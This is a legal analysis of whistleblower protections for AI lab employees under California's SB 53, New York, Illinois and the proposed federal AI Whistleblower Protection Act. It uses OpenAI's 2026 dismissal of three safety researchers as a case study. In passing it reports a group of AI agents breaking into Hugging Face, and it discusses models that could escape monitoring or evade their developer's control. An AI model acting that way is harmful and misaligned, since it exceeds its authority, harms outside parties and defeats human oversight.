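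Even that middle reading is hard to apply in a flat organisation, where people often take on work nobody assigned them. In the imagined lab of sixty people, an engineer might spend March helping to test a model for dangerous abilities and return to training in April. Another might answer security alarms one week in eight. SB 53 does not specify how much of an employee's time the responsibility must take, whether a manager must have assigned it, or whether the employee must still hold it when she reports. The labour-law test for part-time supervisors at least requires a "regular and substantial" share of working time.

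If a lab tells recruits that safety is everyone's job, an engineer could quote that as evidence that the lab had made him responsible for safety risks. The lab would call it a general aspiration. Evidence of specific duties would help him more, such as a roster for responding to security alarms or a framework that gives his team a task.

If the researcher had a permanent seat on the release committee, she would probably lose her protection under the NLRA, but the seat would qualify her for protection under SB 53. Committee members manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so she could report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General on her own, even if the danger broke no law.

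SB 53 also requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights. A developer can post a notice in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. If a company sends the yearly notice to an engineer and later fires him, it will have trouble arguing that he was never covered, unless it sent the notice to everyone as a precaution.

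### Where to report, and what a contract can forbid

A covered employee may report a danger that breaks no law to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. She may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The law does not list journalists or independent safety organisations as recipients, which matters for OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

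Even an employee who stays within official channels can easily misjudge the list of recipients to whom reports are protected. SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who tells the Office of Emergency Services about a danger that breaks no law, even though that office receives the companies' incident reports and accepts reports from the public. The Attorney General is the only state agency on the list. A report to a company lawyer in another department may also be unprotected, because the lawyer may be neither the employee's superior nor a covered employee.

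Luskin notes two ambiguities in the list. It is unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this makes little difference because the federal Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. It is also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Until a court decides, an employee would be safer reporting to an agency before speaking to her representative.

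A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. This ban is broader than section 1102.5, which bans rules and policies but does not mention contracts. SB 53 also bans contracts that stop a covered employee from reporting a violation of law under section 1102.5. Neither ban protects the training engineer if he isn't a covered employee. He could still argue that the lab's standard confidentiality agreement is in effect a policy, or that enforcing it would violate public policy.

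The researcher could still be sued under federal trade secret law. Her report about the night-time monitoring describes a danger that breaks no law, so the federal immunity does not cover it. SB 53 stops the lab from using her contract to block the report, but it does not expressly protect her from such a suit. She could argue that the suit was retaliation, but she would be safer if she explained the danger without including code or training methods.

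Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that it does not share a report with anyone accused in it. Directors therefore receive information that a manager might otherwise keep from them.

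An anonymous report may still identify its author if it describes in detail a test that only one person ran. LawAI also found that an employee may use the internal process if she believes in good faith that a danger exists, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the process properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired her.

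### Proving retaliation

SB 53 makes it easier for employees to win in court. Suppose a lab fires a researcher three weeks after her report and blames missed deadlines. She has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her firing. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired her for legitimate reasons anyway. According to LawAI, existing California law already shifts the burden of proof in the same way for other employees who report violations.

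She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The order could help her far sooner than a case before the Board, which can take years, but it would not stop the lab from disciplining her for unrelated conduct.

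The financial remedies are less clear. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins, but Luskin complains that it does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. LawAI expects a successful employee to recover damages because the new remedies add to those in other California laws. Luskin also notes that the law does not affect arbitration agreements, so a lab might be able to move the case out of open court.

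A lab that retaliates against an employee can face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 under section 1102.5, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks its own framework. LawAI considers the smaller sum too low to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Damages are a larger financial risk for a lab, especially if the employee loses unvested equity worth millions.

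### How the class shrank

The bill was much broader two months before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July version, describes protection for employees and contractors. That version also banned contracts that stopped outside firms from reporting what they learned while assessing catastrophic risks. In a September analysis, the committee explained that recent amendments had removed contractors, leaving outside testers and auditors unprotected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late changes. One change did help whistleblowers by lowering the threshold, which the July version had set at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

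Trade groups wanted the legislature to leave whistleblower law unchanged. In a joint letter that the committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that existing laws protect reports of illegal acts because illegality is a clear standard. They wrote that researchers often disagree about what is risky, so a company cannot know which complaints the law protects. They also objected to a special rule for one industry.

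Their point about clarity is fair, since "catastrophic risk" is much harder to apply than a speed limit. But they were wrong to suggest that existing law filled the gap. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health or safety, but it covers fraud and breaches of securities rules. Newsom's expert group had pointed out the gap in June 2025, when it advised lawmakers to consider protecting reports of risky conduct that breaks company policy but no law.

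LawAI offers a better reason for limiting the class: people who work on these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. A smaller class also means fewer people can send sensitive details outside the company. Neither reason applies well to the training engineer, who saw the monitoring logs himself and wrote to a government office. Reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must weigh trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other officials. The high threshold for harm also excludes most minor complaints, whoever makes them.

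The reasons for the exclusion are even weaker for expert outside testers, though some contractors may legally count as employees. California treats workers as employees unless the company proves that they are free from its control, do work outside its usual business and have an independent trade in that kind of work. A lab that tests its own models every week could struggle to prove that a contractor who does the same tests is working outside its usual business, although the law exempts some professional services from this rule. LawAI thinks a full-time contractor on a long contract might persuade a court that he is an employee.

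A protected report may also achieve little. LawAI warns that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when a company hasn't broken the law. The office could pass the researcher's warning to the legislature, the Governor or a federal agency, but it might have no power to make the lab turn its monitoring back on.

### Which companies it covers

In January 2026 LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. That count probably understates the law's reach now. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so it grows as a lab improves a model. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting the bill that SB 53 would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". The revenue test includes affiliates, so Alphabet's revenue would count for Google DeepMind and SpaceX's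 for xAI.

Labs rarely publish how much computing they use, so an employee at a smaller company may not know whether SB 53 applies to her employer. If the company is a frontier developer, she can report a catastrophic risk from any of its general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about covered employees' reports, which will give a first official indication of how much staff use the law. Courts could clarify its meaning further if employees sue. For example, a case like that of the former xAI engineer, who says the company fired him over safety warnings, could require a court to decide who is "responsible for" a risk. Before then, Congress could pass one of the federal proposals that would override state AI laws.

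### New York and Illinois

The training engineer would have been better off in New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects reports of suspected violations and of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It has no list of catastrophic risks, and LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough. It covers every kind of employee and many independent contractors. Before going to a public body, the worker must generally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer. Exceptions include cases where the public faces an imminent and serious danger, or where the worker reasonably believes the employer would destroy evidence.

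In 2026 New York's Attorney General urged AI insiders to come forward. Her request did not change the law, but section 740 can protect a worker who responds, because the Attorney General's office is a public body. A researcher in New York who worries about a danger that breaks no law should tell a supervisor before contacting the office, unless one of the exceptions applies.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives frontier developers duties similar to those in SB 53. The California committee's September analysis described the Act as having its own protection for employees and contractors, but it was describing an earlier draft. The final law appears to have no such protection, so whistleblowers would have to rely on section 740. The Act should still help them, because a breach of its new duties will be a violation of state law that they can report.

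Illinois's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who believes in good faith that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public, according to LawAI. Employees there therefore don't need an AI measure such as SB 315 to report a danger that breaks no law. Good faith is an easier standard to meet than California's reasonable cause.

| Law | Who can use it | Lawful dangers it covers |
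|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Any employee | None |
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Catastrophic risks |
| New York, section 740 | Employees and many independent contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to the public |
| Illinois, general whistleblower statute | Any employee | Substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public |

Most people who build frontier models work in California, so the broader laws of New York and Illinois will not help them. Someone who works remotely or moves between offices should find out which state's law governs her employment before she reports anything.

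California protects the researcher if she reports suspected violations, or catastrophic dangers that break no law, to her manager or the Attorney General. The team lead has the same protection, whatever his rank, if his project deals with those dangers. Otherwise he is protected only when he reports suspected violations. The self-employed contractor has neither protection unless a court treats him as an employee, though he would probably be protected in New York. None of these whistleblower laws protects any of the three if they take a warning about a model to the press.

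## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI says that Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni mishandled sensitive information, which all three deny. Even if their account is right, the law may give them little protection, because California's whistleblower laws list the people to whom an employee may safely report, and outside safety organisations are not among them.

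### From a safety proposal to a leak investigation

The dispute began over how AI models reason. Many models write out their reasoning in steps before they answer, and staff can read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026 some lab employees worried that companies would adopt designs in which models do more of this reasoning where staff cannot read it. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

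Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal channel with about two dozen OpenAI staff, including the chief scientist. By August he and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

Korbak dealt with Greenblatt on a different matter. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI systems, conduct a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team working with METR. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' records. Korbak says he argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. He communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's chat service and on Signal, an encrypted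 messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about the design of Astra, OpenAI's latest model, and within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, dates the firings to 1 October. Greenblatt denies giving the news site any confidential information.

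### The two accounts

OpenAI's first statement, which Common Dreams reproduced, said the three researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company repeated the accusation on 9 October, citing a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ reported. It has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

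The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing which information they had mishandled. They also say the company gave each of them a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Korbak | He communicated with an outside party through unsanctioned channels | He was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR inquiry, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
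| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it, having asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access |

A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, so it is unclear what it did object to in her case.

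On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and had not leaked the Astra story, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They said they had kept board members and top executives informed of their contacts with outsiders. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep letting its researchers talk to the wider safety field. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with these recommendations.

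The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what the three did, and outsiders have little evidence for judging who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to act if one of the researchers gave such details to an outsider, but a much weaker one if they shared only a policy proposal with the secrets removed.

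Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), accuses OpenAI of making that promise and then firing people for allegedly keeping it. The accusation goes further than the public evidence, since a company can welcome authorised evaluators and still punish unauthorised disclosures. But employees who cannot tell which disclosures are authorised have good reason to stop talking to evaluators altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to speak to evaluators.

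### Lawmakers and regulators

According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and requested a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November.

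The letter repeats a New York Times report that two other OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Because those two employees raised their concerns inside the company, the people they told meet California law's requirements for who receives a warning more easily than Greenblatt or METR does.

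Casar's group could not compel a reply because its party was in the minority. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers, and the power to issue subpoenas, from 3 January 2027. A congressional committee could then demand the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

California's Attorney General sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in the week of the dismissals, and news broke of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI companies' safety practices. Neither is known to concern the three researchers. No lawsuit or Board charge over their dismissal had become public by November.

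### Outside evaluators as a channel

Charlie Bullock of LawAI withheld judgment on the dismissals because he did not know what the researchers had shared. Nolan quotes him as saying that California protects whistleblowers only when they go to the government or report inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and he thought there probably should not be one.

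The text of section 1102.5 and SB 53 supports his view of the current law, because METR and Redwood Research are private organisations with no authority over OpenAI's staff.

Section 1102.5 protects reports to "another employee" with power to investigate. Korbak could try to argue that this covers METR's investigators, because OpenAI had let METR in to investigate. But the investigators worked for METR, so a court would have to read "employee" very broadly to include them.

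The researchers' denials therefore matter less in law than in the public argument. If none of them disclosed a secret and OpenAI had approved every conversation, the dismissals would be unfair, but an employer may fire at-will staff for any reason that no law forbids. Whether the denials are true would matter more in a defamation suit over the company's public statements, which would not depend on whistleblower law.

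The three researchers probably have no easy claim over the phone inspections either. California's Labor Code restricts when employers can ask to see personal messages, but it lets them request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. They may use what they find only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

The gap in the law will affect more people as labs bring evaluators inside. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees'. It told employees to share information with METR's staff, except for categories such as model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months.

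Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. To ask for confirmation, Apollo would presumably have to tell OpenAI what it had heard, and a detailed allegation could reveal who made it. Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If an employee lost her job for telling Apollo that a manager had ignored a failed test, that conversation alone would not entitle her to protection under either Californian law.

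Bullock's reluctance to protect such disclosures makes sense for outside groups in general, since any group can call itself a safety organisation without having secure computers or a duty to the public. His position is harder to defend when the lab has vetted an evaluator, bound it to secrecy and asked it to examine the subject the employee wants to discuss. A legislature could protect reports to those evaluators alone, so that the lab's secrets would go only to organisations it had already chosen to trust.

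### What the three said inside OpenAI

The researchers' better legal argument is based on what they told the company. Balesni took his proposal to a senior executive and a board member, Korbak pressed for METR to have more access, and all three say they raised concerns about the new designs. Under both statutes, the recipient of a report can be someone with authority over the employee.

A bigger obstacle is that Section 1102.5 requires reasonable cause to believe that a law has been broken, and none of the three has publicly named one. Building a model whose reasoning is hard to read is not illegal in itself. They would have a stronger case if OpenAI's published safety framework promised to monitor that reasoning and they had warned an executive that a new design was already breaking the promise. Korbak might also have a claim if he had objected that the limits on METR's inquiry made a public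 statement about catastrophic risk misleading. The published accounts do not show that either happened.

Under SB 53, the researchers' disclosures would not need to concern a breach of law. The researchers were probably covered employees, because they worked on teams concerned with AI safety and with keeping models aligned with human intentions. The dangers listed in the statute include a model that evades its developer's control. But the danger must be "specific and substantial", so a warning that the industry is drifting towards opaque designs is probably too general to qualify. A memo explaining how a particular model already running on the company's computers could escape monitoring and cause mass casualties would come much closer to qualifying.

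### Joint action and rank

The three could easily show that some of their activity was concerted. Balesni wrote his August proposal with colleagues, and Wang and over a thousand other staff of AI companies signed a July letter calling for slower development. But both documents mainly concern what companies should build and how fast. Under the reasoning in *Orchard Park*, where the nursing assistants lost, the NLRA probably does not protect that kind of speech.

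Their October letter is nearer to a workplace complaint, because it says OpenAI's staff no longer know where they stand. They wrote it after OpenAI fired them, so it cannot be the reason they were fired, but their former colleagues could build on it. Section 7 has a good chance of covering two current employees who jointly ask the company when staff may talk to auditors and what the penalty is for getting it wrong, because their jobs depend on those rules. It probably does not cover a petition about model design.

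OpenAI could also argue that some of the three were statutory supervisors. The published accounts describe their projects but include little about their authority over colleagues. Serving as METR's technical contact would not make Korbak a supervisor, because METR's staff were not OpenAI employees. He might be one if he had weighed his colleagues' skills and decided which of them would spend weeks working through the agents' records. The useful evidence for all three would be who approved their colleagues' assignments and whether OpenAI normally followed the three researchers' advice on hiring or pay.

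The company might call Balesni a managerial employee because he was trying to shape its policy. But by his own account, he put a proposal to people who could reject it, as the engineers at General Dynamics did. Access to an executive's email does not make Wang a confidential employee unless she was assisting that executive with labour relations.

### Why the company fired them

A dismissal often follows both protected speech and a real or alleged breach of the rules. The National Labor Relations Board decides these cases with a test from its 1980 decision *Wright Line*, in which a manufacturer had fired a leading union supporter, citing discrepancies in his time records. The General Counsel must show that the employee engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that hostility towards it was a motivating factor in the dismissal. The employer can then win by proving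 that it would probably have fired the employee anyway.

The Supreme Court approved the test in *NLRB v. Transportation Management* (1983). A company had fired Sam Santillo, a bus driver who was recruiting for a union, and said he had left his keys in the bus and taken unauthorised breaks. The company lost because other drivers did the same and it had never fired any of them for it. If OpenAI knew that other staff used disappearing messages with outsiders and did nothing, that would similarly suggest the messages were not the real reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

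OpenAI could cite its firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 as evidence that it treats alleged leaks severely whoever is involved. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also criticised the company's security, so he is a poor example of how it treats people who have never complained. Anyone else whom the investigators questioned in September would be a better comparison. If OpenAI kept people who had broken the same rules but had not campaigned for outside oversight, its explanation would look much weaker.

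On 23 September 2026, eight days before the dismissals, the Board widened the use of *Wright Line* in *Lion Elastomers*. The case concerns misconduct during protected activity, such as swearing at a manager while presenting a grievance. In 2023 the Board had returned to asking whether the misconduct was bad enough, given where and how it happened, for the employee to lose her protection. A federal appeals court set that ruling aside. According to National Law Review, the Board has now held that the court's decision revived the Board's 2020 *General Motors* decision, which applies *Wright Line* to such misconduct.

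Suppose two researchers complain together about understaffing and plan their complaint on a messaging app that their lab forbids. Under the 2023 approach, the Board would have asked whether using the app was serious enough to forfeit their rights. Now the lab wins if it proves that it would have fired them for using the app even if they hadn't been planning a complaint. *General Motors* was about abusive language, so the researchers could argue that its rule doesn't extend to breaches of a security policy.

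Employers also sometimes fire people over misconduct that never happened. In *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964), a company dismissed two union organisers after hearing that they had threatened to use dynamite. They had made no such threat, and the Supreme Court held the dismissals unlawful even though the company had acted in good faith. By the same reasoning, a lab that fires a researcher for allegedly leaking secrets during a protected campaign could lose if the evidence shows she leaked nothing. This would help the three researchers only if the activity that led to the accusation was protected.

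California's test is more favorable to employees. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a salesman said a paint manufacturer had fired him for reporting his supervisor's scheme to mis-tint slow-selling paint, while the company blamed his sales figures. The state's Supreme Court held that he did not have to disprove the company's explanation. As under SB 53, he had to show only that his report contributed to the dismissal, and the company then needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. A lab that left a judge 60% sure it would have fired someone regardless would therefore lose in California, although the same evidence would be enough under *Wright Line*.

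Neither test helps an employee whose speech was never protected. The three would have to overcome that problem before OpenAI's motive mattered.

The researchers would have to file any charge with the Board within six months of their dismissal, by about 1 April 2027. They generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5.

### An executive who objected and a researcher who left

According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026. She had opposed a product launch a few weeks earlier and warned about risks to children. The company denied firing her for her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation.

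As a senior executive, she was very likely a supervisor or a manager, so she probably had no Section 7 rights, whichever account is true. Her rank would not exclude her from section 1102.5, which covers her objections if she raised them with her superiors and had reasonable cause to think the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children. The harms she warned about do not appear to be among the catastrophic risks in SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove that their dismissal was retaliation. That may be too pessimistic for California, where she would not have to disprove OpenAI's explanation.

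Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided the risk of dismissal by resigning before he spoke out. He left in September, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. He later repeated the warning in testimony. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, though his resignation was only one of several pressures on them.

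After he left, Coxon could tell the public and lawmakers what he thought of the danger, whatever his former rank, and he did not need a protected channel to keep his job. He still had a duty to keep Anthropic's secrets, so he was safest giving his own opinion and relying on public facts. A person who resigns gives up a salary, usually any unvested equity, and the access needed to spot further problems, and whistleblower law does not make up for these losses. Resigning and speaking publicly therefore suits a general warning better than a report of one hidden test result, which has more legal protection when made through an official channel.

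California's whistleblower laws do not protect the researcher if the lab fires her for giving a safety warning to an outside evaluator, even one the lab invited in. They do not protect the team lead either, and the lab can also end the self-employed contractor's work over such a warning. The researcher and the lead would be safer taking the warning to a manager or the Attorney General, provided the laws also cover its subject.

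## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would apply nationwide and protect many more people than California does. California protects a warning about a danger that breaks no law only if the warning concerns a catastrophic risk and comes from someone whose job includes dealing with such risks, and it usually doesn't protect contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. According to LawAI, the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that they needed a new law.

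### Who could use it

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It does not exclude supervisors or managers, and it does not define "employee". Federal courts normally give that word its common-law meaning when a statute leaves it undefined, as the Supreme Court did in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992). The common-law test depends mainly on how much the company controls a person's work, so a team lead who assigns projects to colleagues is still an employee.

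The NLRA's exclusion of supervisors should not apply to the bill. A lab might argue that it does, because the bill defines "commerce" by referring to a section of the 1947 labour law that also adopts the NLRA's meanings of "employee" and "supervisor". But the bill borrows only that section's terms about commerce.

The bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered person for work, with no minimum for revenue or computing power. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, points out that the employer need not be an AI lab. The bill could protect a bank clerk who reports that the bank's AI system for approving loans breaks federal lending law.

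### What they could report

An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. A researcher could report that her lab keeps the weights of its best model on poorly protected laptops, even if nobody has stolen them. The definition does not cover attacks by the lab's own models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, nobody acquired OpenAI's technology.

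An employee who had foreseen that attack would have had to report it as an "AI violation". This term covers any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It also covers a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that its AI may pose to the public or national security. In either case, the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that there was a violation.

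The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a case about the chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

Suppose a lab's tests show that long conversations with its new chatbot sometimes strengthen users' delusions, and that some of these users stop taking their medication. The lab adds a message suggesting a break after two hours and releases the chatbot. It has made no false claims, and no law forbids the release. Gantt gives a similar example of a public health danger that would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under California law.

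If the researcher, the team lead and the contractor all reported the test results to the Federal Trade Commission and the lab then stopped employing them, each would have a good claim under the bill, because the tests identify a particular harm and the people likely to suffer it. The bill would also protect the training engineer whose lab switched off its monitoring at night, if he reported a specific danger, because protection does not depend on whether safety was part of his job.

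The lab's best defence is that it responded by adding the message. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments, that an employer could point to any response, "however cosmetic". They say that the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and would make employees prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. That overstates the burden, because an employee would only need a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. Test results showing that users ignored the message would probably be enough.

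The wording creates a worse problem for the first person to notice a danger. If the researcher tells her manager on the day she finds it, the lab has had no chance to respond and could argue that there was no failure for her to report. A court might reject that argument because the bill expressly protects reports to managers. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

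### Whom they could tell

| Recipient | Would the bill protect the report? |
|---|---|
| A manager with authority over the whistleblower | Yes |
| A colleague she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem | Yes |
| A federal regulator, a law enforcement agency or the US Attorney General | Yes |
| A member or committee of Congress | Yes |
| A state attorney general | Probably, because the bill does not limit "law enforcement agency" to federal ones |
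| An evaluator working inside the lab | Uncertain |
| An outside safety organisation | No |
| A journalist | No |

The uncertainty about evaluators comes from the phrase "another individual working for the employer", which is broader than California's "another employee". An evaluator the lab pays and has asked to investigate might qualify, but the lab would argue that someone from an independent organisation works for that organisation, not the lab. The bill would therefore have done little to protect communications with outsiders by the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, though it might have covered some of what they told executives.

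Gitau and colleagues would also protect some public disclosures. An employee could go to the press if she had already used another channel and nobody had acted adequately within a reasonable time. She could go directly to the press if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that an official report would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Public disclosure of classified information would never be protected.

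Protection for going directly to the public is not unprecedented in the United States, although they describe it that way. Most private-sector laws don't provide it, but the law for federal employees does. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was removing marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert.

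### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

A whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor, under a procedure that Congress wrote for aviation workers. The burden of proof would work as it does under SB 53. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith.

The bill sets separate deadlines for complaining to the Department of Labor and for suing. An employee must complain to the department before she can sue, and the aviation whistleblower procedure that the bill adopts gives her only 90 days to do so. The bill doesn't extend this limit. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period, and the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes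 a minimum of three years, but both periods apply to the lawsuit. She could not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she knew or should have known the important facts. Someone who knows at once why she lost her job therefore has three years to sue. A dismissed employee who relied on the six-year figure could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her claim.

An employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Unlike a successful SEC whistleblower, she would get no share of any fine. Gitau and colleagues want to add court orders that protect employees during a case. The aviation whistleblower procedure already provides part of this protection, because the Labor Department can order an employer to take someone back once it finds reasonable cause, before a full hearing.

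It is less clear whether "back pay" includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose a researcher loses $250,000 in salary and $300,000 in equity before she wins. Double back pay would be $1.1 million if equity counts and $500,000 if it does not. The smaller sum is less than the $550,000 she lost, so she would have to recover the rest as compensation. A California court has held that stock options are not wages, which gives a lab an argument for paying the smaller sum.

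The bill offers former staff better protection against the kind of threat OpenAI made. It forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so cancelling a former employee's vested equity because she had reported a danger should count as retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues still want the bill to mention equity explicitly, to spare employees years of litigation over whether it is covered.

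No contract could waive these rights, and a lab could not require arbitration before a whistleblower sought a remedy. A confidentiality agreement therefore could not take away a report's protection. The bill would not affect a non-disparagement clause that a lab used against a critical newspaper article, because the article would not be a protected disclosure.

### Proposals to widen the bill

Charlie Bullock told Lawfare's podcast *A Right to Warn* that at worst the bill "doesn't go far enough". Sayidali and colleagues made a similar case in August 2026. Their most convincing proposal is to ban agreements that frighten employees into silence. They would model the ban on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which has been tested by years of enforcement. The bill would stop a lab from enforcing such an agreement against a whistleblower but would not penalise the lab for writing one. A report in March by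 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that.

They also object that the bill protects only people whom a company pays. Unpaid academics and volunteers who look for flaws in models have no protection if a lab cuts off their access. If someone works for an outside testing organisation, her employer could not punish her for telling a regulator about the lab, but the lab could stop working with the organisation. She might also have no protection if she reported the problem to the lab's head of safety, because the bill covers internal reports only when they go to someone at her own employer.

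Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone a lab has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This limit makes sense because the lab has already vetted those people. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a lab can fairly end someone's access for breaking its terms, so a court would still have to decide whether the breach was the lab's real reason.

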